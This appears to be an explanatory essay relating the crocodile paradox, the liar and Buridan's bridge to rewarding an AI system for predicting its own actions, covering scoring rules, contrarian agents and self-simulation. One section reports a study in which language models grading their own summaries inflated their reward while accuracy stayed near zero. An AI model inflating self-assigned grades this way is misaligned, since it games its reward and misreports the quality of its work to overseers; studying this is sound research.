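# Rewarding an AI system for predicting its own actions, and the crocodile paradox

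## What is the crocodile paradox, and what does it mean to reward self-prediction?

The crocodile paradox is an ancient Greek logic puzzle about a promise that depends on a prediction. The promise, called a crocodile promise here, is to do something if and only if someone else correctly predicts whether the promiser will do it. The promiser can keep the promise if the other person predicts that they will do it, but not if the prediction is that they won't. Logicians group the puzzle with the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false".

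A trainer can ask an AI system what it will do next, watch what it does, and reward it if the prediction was correct. This resembles the crocodile's offer, which also makes a benefit depend on correctly predicting an act. Whether the resemblance goes any deeper depends on exactly what the crocodile promised, and the surviving texts give different versions of the promise.

### What Lucian's crocodile asks

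The best-known ancient telling is in a comic sketch by Lucian of Samosata, a Greek satirist of the second century AD. The sketch, known in English as *Philosophies for Sale* and often cited by scholars as *Vitarum auctio*, has Zeus and Hermes auctioning off philosophers, including Chrysippus, the Stoic logician of the third century BC. In A. M. Harmon's translation (1915), Chrysippus shows off his word-snares to a customer. He asks the customer to suppose that a crocodile finds his child straying beside a river, seizes the child, and promises to give the child back if he can say truly what the crocodile intended to do about returning the child. The customer cannot work out which reply would save the child, and begs Chrysippus to answer for him before the crocodile eats it. Chrysippus tells him to take courage and goes on to other puzzles, and Lucian never supplies a solution.

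Chrysippus may have invented the crocodile paradox, but his books have not survived. The novelist James Enge, who read Lucian in Greek, thinks Chrysippus is the probable source. In *"Ixnay on the Ocodilecray!" Lucian Against the Paradoctors*, Enge also points to another of Lucian's dialogues, in which the ghost of Diogenes sends word to the living philosophers to stop "making crocodiles". Lucian evidently expected his audience to know the paradox already.

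If so, some of them may have noticed that Lucian had changed the puzzle. His crocodile asks what it intends to do, but the paradox only works if it asks what it will do. Three English translations agree that the question is about intention. Harmon wrote "intended", the Fowler brothers' version of Lucian's *Vitarum auctio* (1905) has the parent guess whether the crocodile "means to restore him", and Emily James Smith's 1892 translation has the parent guess whether it "had determined" to. In a footnote, Harmon said he thought Lucian had chosen his verbs to spoil the puzzle on purpose, because nobody has to carry out an intention.

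Suppose the crocodile had decided to eat the child, and the parent answers, "You had decided not to give him back." The answer is right, so the crocodile owes the parent the child and can hand him over. Doing so does not make the answer wrong, because the answer was about the crocodile's earlier decision, which a later change of mind does not alter. The parent may well guess wrong, but the crocodile can keep its word whatever the guess.

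Tellers of the story have switched between the two questions. In an appendix that Enge quotes, the Fowlers themselves restated the puzzle as one about what the crocodile will do. The literary scholar Tim Conley found the same version in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, where the mother must say what the crocodile was going to do with the child, eat it or not eat it. His *Did he bring his crocodile?* suggests that Lucian introduced the question of intention as mockery, and that Joyce's wording is closer to the Stoic original. That seems likely enough, though nobody can be sure because the original is lost.

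The two questions also differ in their resolution, the procedure that decides whether a prediction was correct. Anyone on the river bank can resolve a prediction about what the crocodile does, but only the crocodile knows what it intends, and it has good reason to lie.

### The promise in symbols

From here on the crocodile asks about its act. Let R stand for "the crocodile returns the child" and P for "the parent predicts that it will". The crocodile accepts only two answers, so if P is false the parent has predicted that it will not. The prediction is correct when P and R match, both true or both false, which logicians write as "P if and only if R". The crocodile promises to return the child exactly when the prediction is correct:

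R if and only if (P if and only if R).

Whether the crocodile keeps its promise depends only on what the parent predicts, not on what the crocodile does. Suppose P is true. Then "P if and only if R" has the same truth value as R, so the promise becomes "R if and only if R", which is always true. Now suppose P is false. Then "P if and only if R" has the opposite truth value to R, so the promise becomes "R if and only if not R", which is always false. The whole promise is therefore equivalent to P.

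The table lists the four cases and splits the promise into two halves, "if you are right, I return him" and "if you are wrong, I do not". A conditional promise counts as kept when its condition is not met. For example, someone who promises to pay you if it rains has not broken that promise on a dry day, whether or not they pay.

| The parent's prediction | The crocodile's act | Is the prediction correct? | "If you are right, I return him" | "If you are wrong, I do not" | The whole promise |
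|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You will return him" | Returns the child | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "You will return him" | Does not return the child | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "You will not return him" | Returns the child | No | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| "You will not return him" | Does not return the child | Yes | Broken | Kept | Broken |

The paradox requires both halves of the crocodile's promise, which are to return the child if the parent predicts correctly and to withhold him if the parent predicts wrongly. If the crocodile had promised only the first, it could keep its promise by returning the child whatever the parent predicted. Returning him after "you will not return him" would make the parent wrong, but the promise would not cover wrong predictions. If it had promised only the second, it could keep its promise by withholding the child whatever the parent predicted. When it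 has promised both and the parent says "you will not return him", returning the child breaks the second half and withholding him breaks the first.

Lucian's crocodile makes only the one-way promise. It promises to return the child for a true answer but doesn't say what it will do after a false one. So his version fails to be a paradox for two separate reasons, the one-way promise and the question about intention. The second reason is easy to see in symbols. Let I stand for "the crocodile had already decided to return the child", and the two-way promise becomes R if and only if (P if and only if I). R no longer appears on both sides. Once the parent has answered, P and I are both fixed, and the crocodile only has to act accordingly.

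In conversation, people often hear "I will if you do" as also meaning "I won't if you don't", which is presumably why so few tellers notice which of the two promises they have written down. The difference can decide the argument, though. Conley reprints a version from an 1867 New York magazine, which leaves the dispute unresolved. In it, the crocodile promises to give the baby back if the mother correctly says what will happen to the baby. She says, "You will not give it back." The crocodile argues that it keeps the baby either way, because if she is right, it cannot return the baby without making her words untrue, and if she is wrong, she has not met the terms. The mother argues that she gets the baby either way, because if she is right, the agreement obliges the crocodile to return the baby, and if she is wrong, that can only be because it has returned the baby.

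Under the one-way promise, the mother is right, because returning the baby is the only act that keeps the crocodile's word. If the crocodile had also promised to withhold the baby after a false answer, neither side would win. The mother and the crocodile each appeal to the agreement in one case and to the facts in the other, ignoring what the agreement requires when the facts suit them better. Harmon's footnote contains a similar mistake, or a deliberate trick by the crocodile. In his repaired version, the crocodile asks what it will do, the father says it will not give the child up, and the crocodile replies that he is right and that it therefore won't. The crocodile keeps the child, but only by breaking its promise to reward a right answer.

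### Carroll's verdict

Lewis Carroll gives the crocodile's promise in full in *Symbolic Logic. Part II*, a logic textbook he left unpublished in proofs from 1896 and 1897. If the mother says truly what the crocodile will do, it will return her baby; if not, it will devour the baby. She says it will devour the baby. Carroll mentions that the German philosopher Hermann Lotze had seen no way out of the dilemma, and says that symbolic logic is enough to solve it.

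Carroll's solution uses three statements: the mother speaks truly, the crocodile keeps his word, and the crocodile devours the baby. Assume that the crocodile keeps his word. If he devours the baby, the mother has spoken truly, and he ought to have restored it. If he restores the baby, she has spoken falsely, and he ought to have devoured it. Both cases contradict the assumption, so Carroll concludes, "Whatever the Crocodile does, he breaks his word." Carroll adds that since the crocodile can't save his honour, he will no doubt follow his second ruling passion, his love of babies.

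Carroll leaves the other prediction as an exercise but gives the answer. If the mother had said "You will restore the Baby", the crocodile would have kept his word whatever he did, and Carroll feared that the result for the baby would be much the same. These verdicts match the table row for row. The word "paradox" tends to obscure the fact that this prediction makes the promise possible to keep but does nothing to protect the child.

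Carroll argues by contradiction. He assumes that the crocodile keeps its promise, derives an absurdity, and so rejects the assumption. The crocodile can still return the child or not return it. It has just made a promise it cannot keep, as a person would by swearing to be in both Athens and Rome at noon tomorrow.

The crocodile acts once, by some deadline, and breaks its word. This is easy to miss because someone trying to work out what the promise requires can seem to go round in circles forever. Enge describes the reasoning that way: the parent says the crocodile won't return the child, so the crocodile has to return him, so the parent was wrong, so the crocodile keeps him, so the parent was right, and so on. Conley quotes a 1905 editor of Lucian who passes on practical advice from "the humane grammarians" that the parent should say "You will not", take the child when the crocodile hands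 him over, and run.

The crocodile's promise becomes impossible to keep only if the parent makes one particular prediction, whereas the liar sentence is paradoxical as soon as someone utters it. The philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis, who has also recast the story as a game between the crocodile and the parents, makes this point in a 2016 paper that Spalding (2025) quotes in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox*.

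### The liar, the truth-teller and the bridge

Each of the two predictions in the crocodile paradox corresponds to a sentence about its own truth. One is the liar, "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so it has no consistent truth value. The other is "This sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller. It has the opposite problem, because it can consistently be either true or false, and logic gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

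Promises can produce both patterns. In Oxford University Press' *Paradoxes and promises*, a roommate promises on Tuesday night to utter only truths on Wednesday. All day she remarks that grass is green and the sky is blue. If her last words before falling asleep are "I kept my promise", they are like the truth-teller, since the whole record is consistent whether those words are true or false. If she says "I didn't keep my promise" instead, her words are like the liar. Most listeners would still take "I kept my promise" as true, which the article attributes to their habit of expecting people to tell the truth and keep promises. That habit is a reason to interpret her charitably, but the record would still be consistent if her last words were false.

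Suppose the crocodile keeps its two-way promise, so that it returns the child if and only if the prediction is correct. Returning the child would make "you will return him" correct, so that prediction is correct if and only if it is correct, as with the truth-teller sentence. Returning the child would make "you will not return him" wrong, so that prediction is correct if and only if it is wrong, as with the liar sentence. Carroll set the two sentences side by side in the same chapter. He found that "I am telling a lie" leads to absurdity if it can refer to itself, while "I am telling the truth" leads to no result.

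The liar paradox, however, is much harder to resolve. Saying that some sentences are neither true nor false is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains that "This sentence is not true" revives the problem, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true. To escape the paradox, we have to give up something basic about truth or logic. We don't have to do that for the crocodile paradox. "You will not return him" is an ordinary claim about the future, true if the crocodile eats the child and false if it gives him back. It follows the liar's pattern only if we assume that the crocodile keeps its word, and Carroll's proof gives us reason to drop that assumption.

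Medieval logicians studied many puzzles of this sort, which they called insolubles. One of them, included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Insolubles*, is about a bridge and is usually named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. *Truth and Falsity in Buridan's Bridge* (Égré, 2022) reconstructs Buridan's argument step by step. Socrates pleads to cross a bridge that Plato guards. Plato, irritated, swears that he will let Socrates cross if the first thing he says is true, and throw him in the water if it is false. Socrates says, "You will throw me in the water."

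This case has the same structure as the crocodile's promise followed by the unlucky prediction, with letting Socrates cross in place of returning the child. The one real difference is that Plato left Socrates free to say anything. If Socrates had said that two and two make four, he would have crossed. The truth of his statement depended on what Plato would do only because he chose to predict it. The crocodile asks about its own act, so any answer bears on its promise.

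Buridan argued that Socrates's sentence is true or false, like any other, though nobody can know which until Plato acts. He held that Plato's oath is false, because whatever Plato does will differ from what he swore, and that Plato is therefore not bound by it. Buridan thought Plato should never have sworn the oath without an exception for replies that make it impossible to keep. Égré shows that the argument needs only classical logic. He also points out that the logician Alonzo Church, apparently without knowing Buridan's version, set a similar problem as a textbook exercise in 1956, in which the student must prove that the law governing the bridge has not been obeyed.

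Other solutions exist, and Égré is more sympathetic to some of them than Buridan would have been. Thomas Bradwardine, writing shortly before Buridan, assumed that the rule of the bridge holds and concluded that Socrates's sentence is false. This solution has a serious drawback, because Bradwardine had to accept that Socrates will not cross while denying that it is true to say so. In *Don Quixote*, Cervantes gives the problem to Sancho Panza as a legal case, with a gallows in place of the river. Sancho finds the reasons for hanging the man and for freeing him exactly balanced, and lets him go because mercy is better. The philosopher Dale Jacquette argued in 1991 that the sentence is neither true without qualification nor false without qualification. On that view, Plato's oath does not cover the sentence, so Plato may do as he pleases.

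Égré thinks that Sancho's remarks and Jacquette's can both support the view that "You will throw me in the water" is true and false at once. But he notes that once Socrates has crossed the bridge and stayed dry, the sentence looks only false. He suggests that one way out is to separate the status of the prediction when Socrates utters it from the status of the outcome later. That may be a good move in the theory of truth, but it makes little difference to anyone who has to resolve the prediction after the event. For that purpose, Buridan's answer seems right that the prediction turned out either true or false, and the promise was a bad one.

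### Models, policies and rewards

In Bradwardine's second version of the puzzle, everyone who says nothing false will receive a penny, and nobody else will. Socrates says that he will not receive a penny. The puzzle works as before, with the penny in place of the child. We can call whoever hands out the reward in these stories the payer, whether that is a crocodile, a bridge-keeper or a paymaster. In AI, the payer is a trainer, or more often a small scoring program the trainer has written.

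The AI system being rewarded is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. Operators can reduce the randomness or have the software always pick the most probable token.

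A model's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it picks an action in each situation. For a chatbot, an action is a piece of text; for a model that operates a computer, it may be a command or a click. Suppose someone asks a model to recommend either Lisbon or Prague for a weekend away, and its policy gives Lisbon a probability of 70 percent and Prague 30 percent. In a hundred fresh conversations, it will recommend Lisbon about seventy times. This parallels Lucian's two questions only loosely, since a probability of 70 percent is not a decision to do anything. The 70 percent is already a fact before anybody asks, as the crocodile's decision was, and an outsider can estimate it by running the question many times. The recommendation in the next conversation has yet to happen.

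The probabilities come from the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on something narrower, such as a few thousand questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to produce text like those examples.

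Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model produces an output, the payer assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable. "Paying" a model is shorthand for this process. The model has no money and need not want anything, but the reward changes how it will behave next time. The parent in the crocodile paradox, by contrast, wants the child back, and getting the child back would not change the parent in this way.

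A self-prediction is a model's statement about what it will do, or would do, in a given situation. Rewarding self-prediction means asking the model for such a statement, observing what it does in that situation, and giving it a higher reward when the prediction matches the behaviour.

### Scoring a probability

Agreement is easy to judge when the prediction is simply "Lisbon". A probability is harder to judge, because "70 percent Lisbon" is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong after a single recommendation. Forecasters faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and they developed scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The most familiar is the Brier score, proposed in 1950 by the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event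 happens and 0 if it does not. The score is a penalty, so lower is better.

Say a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7. If it rains, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)², which is 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. Suppose that 0.7 is also the real chance of rain. On average, then, the forecaster's penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A bolder forecaster who announced certain rain would pay nothing on the wet days and a full 1 on the dry ones, for an average of 0.30. A timid one who always said 0.5 would pay 0.25 every day. The honest number does best, and this is no accident of the example. If the real chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average penalty works out as

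(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the weather itself, and no forecast can reduce it.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast scores best on average when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Rain meets that condition, since a forecast doesn't change whether it rains. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the real chance of rain is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of certain rain scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score removes this advantage by squaring the error. Lower Brier scores are better, so a trainer can subtract the score from 1 to use it as a reward.

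### A model, two cities and a point

The simplest arrangement for a language model doesn't use probabilities. A trainer writes to the model: "In my next message I will ask you to recommend Lisbon or Prague for a weekend. Which will you recommend?" The model names one city. The trainer then asks for the recommendation, and the model gives it. A scoring program records a reward of 1 if the recommendation matches the prediction and 0 if it does not.

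The model whose policy favours Lisbon by 70 to 30 earns 0.7 on average if it predicts Lisbon and 0.3 if it predicts Prague, assuming for now that its first answer has no effect on its second. Reinforcement learning on this reward will therefore make the model more likely to answer "Lisbon" to the first message. Because that answer earns the most whether the model would choose Lisbon 51 or 99 percent of the time, a trainer who wanted to know how strong the preference is would have to ask for a probability and score it with something like Brier's rule.

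Here the model has to predict which city it will recommend. If the trainer asked it to predict its own reward instead, the paradox of Socrates and the penny would recur. In the plain version, if the model answers "Lisbon" to the first message and then recommends Prague, the program records a 0 and the trainer goes on to the next pair of questions.

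## Does a reward for predicting one's own action contain the same contradiction?

The contradiction does not arise in the ordinary arrangement, where a model predicts its own action and someone else gives the reward afterwards. If the model says it will recommend Lisbon and then recommends Prague, a trainer who records a 0 has followed the rule exactly. The crocodile cannot withhold its reward in the same way, because the reward is returning the child, which is the act the parent has to predict. The contradiction returns only if the model has to predict the reward itself, or if the reward arrives early enough to determine what the model does.

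### The formula for the reward

Call the model's action a and the reward r. The trainer's rule is:

r = 1 if the prediction equals a, and r = 0 otherwise.

When the scoring program applies this rule, its log already contains both the prediction and the action. They either match or they don't, so r has exactly one value, 1 or 0. This requires only that a has a value before anyone consults r. It holds whether the model is honest or deceptive, however random its policy is, and even if the model looks back at its prediction before it acts.

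For the crocodile, a and r are the same thing. Write 1 for returning the child and 0 for keeping him, and the rule becomes:

r = 1 if the prediction equals r, and r = 0 otherwise.

Both r = 1 and r = 0 satisfy the rule if the parent predicts 1, and neither does if the parent predicts 0. This restates, in the notation of rewards, the earlier result that whether the promise is kept depends only on what the parent predicts.

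The reward r does not influence the action that it scores, even though reinforcement learning uses rewards to change later actions. The reward in round 12 adjusts the parameters after that round's action is already in the log, so it may change the action in round 13 but not the one in round 12. A model might also choose an action because it expects a reward, but that expectation exists before the reward does and can be mistaken.

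The table applies the rule to five arrangements. One of them involves a contrarian agent, which does the opposite of whatever anyone has predicted.

| Arrangement | Reward after one prediction | Reward after the other |
|---|---|---|
| The action ignores the prediction (here the model recommends Lisbon whatever it said) | "Lisbon": 1 | "Prague": 0 |
| The model copies its prediction | "Lisbon": 1 | "Prague": 1 |
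| A contrarian agent does the opposite of its prediction | "Lisbon": 0 | "Prague": 0 |
| The model predicts whether this very prediction will earn a reward | "It will": 1 and 0 both obey the rule | "It won't": neither 1 nor 0 obeys the rule |
| Payment comes first, and the model recommends Lisbon if it gets the reward and Prague if it doesn't | "Lisbon": 1 and 0 both obey the rule | "Prague": neither 1 nor 0 obeys the rule |

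The contrarian creates no contradiction, because its predictions are always wrong and it consistently scores zero. The copying model always scores full marks, and the incentive to become like it is a practical problem for the trainer rather than a logical one.

### Predicting the payment, and paying too early

Suppose the trainer asks, "Will you get a reward for your answer to this question?" and promises to reward the answer if and only if it is correct. This is the same problem as Socrates and the penny. If the model answers "no", the trainer breaks the promise whether or not the model gets the reward. If the model answers "yes", the trainer keeps the promise either way.

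A scoring program would still produce a number. Suppose the recorded reward starts at 0. The program compares the answer "no" with that 0, finds a match, and changes the reward to 1. If it stops there, it has rewarded a wrong prediction. If its author wrote it to check again after every change, it will switch between 0 and 1 until somebody turns it off. Any version that finishes has broken the rule, just as Carroll's crocodile breaks his word whatever he does.

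The problem comes from the words "this question". A trainer can safely ask the model which city it will recommend, and then ask whether it expects that prediction to earn a reward. The second question is about the model's confidence in something it has already said, and the trainer can score the answer once the model makes its recommendation.

Giving the reward before the action can cause the same problem, because the reward can change the action. Suppose a model is about to test a piece of software, and the reward is an extra hour of computing time. The model will run the full set of tests if it gets the hour and only a short set if it doesn't. Its operator promises to grant the hour if and only if the model correctly predicts which set it will run, and must decide before testing begins. The model predicts the short set. If the operator grants the hour, the model runs the full set, so the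 prediction was wrong and the operator should have refused. If the operator refuses, the model runs the short set, so the prediction was right and the operator should have granted the hour. If the model had predicted the full set, the operator could have kept the promise either way, since granting the hour would have made the prediction true and refusing would have made it false.

Giving the reward early causes no contradiction if the action doesn't depend on it. If a model will run the short set with or without the hour, whoever gives the reward in advance may guess the action wrong, but a correct guess is possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action is a number that reaches the training algorithm after the action, so the model cannot act on it. The crocodile's problem is more likely to arise when the reward is something the model can use, such as time, money or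 access to a tool.

Other payment conditions can be applied but are still odd. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, imagines a Mr. Z. who offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take one box or both, and Mr. Z. will also pay him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking both is the rational choice, so Adam thinks of taking one and collecting the bonus. But giving up $10 to gain $100 would be rational, so it would not earn the bonus, and whichever option Adam picks, he will wish he had picked the other.

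Gaifman compares this to the liar sentence, except that once Adam has chosen, there is a definite answer to whether he met Mr. Z.'s condition. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing it was the worse choice, he qualifies for the $100 and will probably be surprised to get it. In a companion puzzle, which Gaifman compares to the truth-teller, Mr. Z. pays the bonus for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and collects it. The bonus still gives him no extra reason to act, because if he paid someone $11 to open a box containing $10, he would be acting irrationally and would lose the bonus. Gaifman concludes that Adam cannot use either condition while he is deliberating. Mr. Z. can still use them, because he only judges a choice that Adam has already made.

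### A model that marks its own answers

A model that scores its own predictions has both of the crocodile's roles, since the crocodile decides the reward and also performs the act that the parent must predict. The effect depends on which part of the scoring the model takes over. If the model only compares the word "Lisbon" in the prediction with the word "Lisbon" in the recommendation, and reports the match correctly, the formula for r still holds. If the model instead gives itself a mark, g, and the training algorithm uses that mark as the reward, the rule becomes r = g. This rule contains no contradiction, because each mark produces exactly one reward. But the reward no longer depends on the prediction or the action, so the model can predict Lisbon, recommend Prague and still give itself a 1.

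Training can push a model into doing something very like this. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. ("Wireheading" means getting reward by tampering with how it is measured.) When the models had to summarise news articles in a sentence and their own grades served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. When the reward came from the outside measure instead, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

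Reward explains only part of the inflation. Models that graded themselves but were rewarded according to the outside measure still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 for models whose grades were their reward. Models in the second group inflated their grades by only about 0.20 when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, a task where right and wrong are clearer. The other model, Mistral-7B, still learned arithmetic when its own grades were its reward, reaching an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting had the models grade finished work rather than predictions about themselves, but the same incentive would apply to a model that decided whether its own prediction had come true.

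Self-grading doesn't always go this way. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a model called Qwen-32B graded its own answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. The paper reports that the model's grading did not get worse, and that a separate model, GPT-4.1, found improvement in most aspects of its answers, although they also became longer and less clear. A likely reason for the difference is that the rubric experiment did not explicitly train the model to grade, whereas Africa and Ting's training adjusted the grades along with the answers, so it could raise the reward directly by raising the grades.

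Letting a system grade its own predictions is therefore harmful when training can raise its score without making the predictions more accurate. This problem is easy to avoid in the two-city example because a few lines of code can check whether two words match.

### "Will your next word be 'no'?"

Even if whoever gives the reward is impartial, a question can leave the model with no correct answer. In *Alien Outlooks*, Pickover imagines an alien who asks, "Will your next word be 'no'?" and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer is itself the action being predicted. If a model says "yes", it predicts that its next word will be "no", but that word is "yes". If it says "no", it predicts that its next word will not be "no", but it is. Both answers are wrong, and each gets a definite score of 0.

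The wording of the question makes the model do the opposite of what it predicts, whatever its policy. Unlike the question about a reward for this very answer, this one is about which word the model produces, and that can be checked in the log. The model can't answer correctly because the alien allows it only one word. With two, it could correctly reply "Honestly, no", since its next word would be "Honestly".

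In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael puts nearly the same question to an oracle that displays its answers in an output channel. The oracle has to say whether the answer it is about to display is "no", and it cannot answer correctly. If someone instead asks whether the answer will be "yes", both "yes" and "no" are correct, because displaying either answer makes it true. A scoring program would give either answer a 1.

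The question seems more troubling if whoever answers it must tell the truth. Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, pose it to three gods. True always speaks truly, False always speaks falsely, and Random decides which word to say by tossing a coin in his head. If someone asks True whether he will answer with the word that means "no" in his language, he has no truthful reply, and his head explodes. Random answers the same question with whichever word the coin toss selects.

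True's head explodes because the puzzle requires him to reply but makes him unable to answer falsely. A language model is much more like Random, because sampling can pick either word, whether or not it is correct. Training may have made true answers more probable in general, but false ones are still possible.

### Can a contrarian defeat any predictor?

Contrarian agents are easy to build. Ismael describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction that it will flash green, and green when given the prediction that it will flash red. The encyclopedia entry *Self Prediction* makes a similar point with a simple machine that falsifies any prediction it receives, though nobody would say it has free will.

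The box is unpredictable only to someone who has to enter the prediction into it. Anyone else who sees "green" go in knows that red will come out. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe from prediction by something inside it. In a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix the future, the outside observer could in principle predict everything. A scoring program is inside the universe, but it only needs to keep its forecast from reaching the box. *Self Prediction* suggests forecasting from a dungeon or a distant planet.

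The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that keeping a prediction secret might not be enough. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a person who would rather prove the predictor wrong than have the best available option. This person also knows everything the predictor is relying on and has time to work out what it implies before choosing. If the predictor's information implies that the person will choose Lisbon, the person can draw the same conclusion and so chooses Prague. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all. It was already known that announcing a prediction can spoil it, but Scriven made the stronger claim that in a case like this the prediction can't be made even in secret.

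The predictor can't succeed by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the contrarian can reproduce the reversal too. However many times the predictor revises its prediction, the contrarian only has to reproduce the final one and do the opposite.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson gave a better reply by identifying a hidden assumption in the argument. To show that the choice is unpredictable in principle, Scriven has to give the predictor enough calculation to finish its prediction, because otherwise its failure shows only that this predictor was too weak. He also has to give the contrarian enough calculation to reproduce that prediction. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does, and Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility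 Premise and see no reason to accept it.

The premise is easy to miss because two similar claims are true. For any contrarian, a predictor could in principle do enough calculation to finish, and for any predictor, a contrarian could do the same. It does not follow that both can do enough against each other, just as two people cannot each be taller than the other, even though either could have been the taller one.

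Scriven could try to avoid the Compatibility Premise by giving the contrarian unlimited calculation and letting it delay its choice until it finishes. Lewis and Richardson reply that if a contrarian can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. They do grant Scriven the weaker claim that every predictor has some possible contrarian it cannot predict.

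Their reply seems right, but it doesn't help a model that can read its own prediction. A contrarian that sees the prediction "Lisbon" can just say "Prague" without having to reproduce anything. As Ismael points out, once the predictor has to reveal its prediction, extra speed and computing power make no difference.

The reply becomes relevant if a trainer asks for the prediction in one conversation and observes the action in another. Suppose a contrarian model knows about this arrangement. To choose its action, it has to work out what it predicted. But to make that prediction, it has to work out what it will do once it has worked out the prediction. The same model does both with about the same amount of computation, so there is no reason to expect it to finish both. It would have to guess in at least one of the conversations, and perhaps in both. The trainer could still compare the prediction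 with the action and record a 1 or a 0.

### Simulating oneself

Running out of time is a different problem from contradicting oneself. Suppose a program must simulate all of its own behaviour, including its action, before it acts. The simulated program must also run a simulation of itself, and so on. If the real program acted at step 1,000, it would first have had to simulate all 1,000 steps, and each simulated step takes at least one real step. It would then need another step to act, so it could act at step 1,001 at the earliest, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out every other step, so the program never acts.

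An agent can predict its own action without simulating itself. A program can write "Lisbon" to a file, read the file and recommend Lisbon, which makes its prediction correct. A language model can do the same, because its earlier answer is still part of the text when it produces the recommendation. Izolda Takács therefore goes too far in concluding that a physical agent's prediction of itself is "objectively impossible". An agent that sees its prediction can act to make it true, even if it may also be able to make it false.

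People often support claims like hers with results from the theory of computation, especially the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a tester program could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs the tester to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if the tester outputs yes, and stops if it outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the tester predicted. The tester is wrong about D, so no tester can be right about every program.

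D does the opposite of what the tester predicts, and the proof is by contradiction, like Carroll's. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) traces this kind of construction, called diagonalisation, from Georg Cantor through Kurt Gödel to Turing. It also describes David Wolpert's more recent proof that any finite device for making inferences can be put in a physical situation that forces its prediction to be wrong. The prediction can still be right in many other situations. Likewise, the halting proof rules out a tester that works for every program, but a program that only prints "Lisbon" clearly stops. A chatbot also always stops if its operator limits the length of its replies.

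A program can contain a full description of itself, which removes another possible obstacle to self-prediction. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that for any computable procedure that uses a program's source code, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own source code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine. They note that this doesn't show that current language models contain anything like this program, and they find no evidence of complete self-access in existing systems.

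Having the code does not guarantee an answer either. The theorem provides a program that simulates itself, waits for the result and outputs the opposite. If this program output 1, its simulation would also have output 1, so it should have output 0. Outputting 0 leads to a similar contradiction. The program can only run forever without output, which is consistent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a related machine an oracle instead of a simulation. The machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the opposite of what the answer indicates. Neither fixed answer can be right, but a random one can be consistent.

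Computing power is not the main obstacle to predicting your own decision. If you could simulate the decision beforehand, you would know the result while you were still deciding, and you could decide against it. Ismael makes this point in response to Seth Lloyd's argument that deliberating is the only sure way to find out what you will decide, because no general method can tell in advance whether you will reach a decision, and simulating the process takes at least as much work as going through it. Ismael objects that neither a faster method nor a solution to the halting problem would help.

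## Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

A person who is still deciding can guess what she will do, but she can also make the guess wrong by deciding otherwise. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that she should therefore assign no probabilities to her own options, and the philosopher Isaac Levi came to agree. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If this is right, an agent that is still choosing between Lisbon and Prague cannot honestly say how likely it is to pick Lisbon. The main argument for the slogan, which is about betting, probably doesn't prove that much, but it does show that an agent can win a bet on its own choice without knowing anything about itself.

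### A bet on your own choice

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed measuring credences by bets. If you would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.7.

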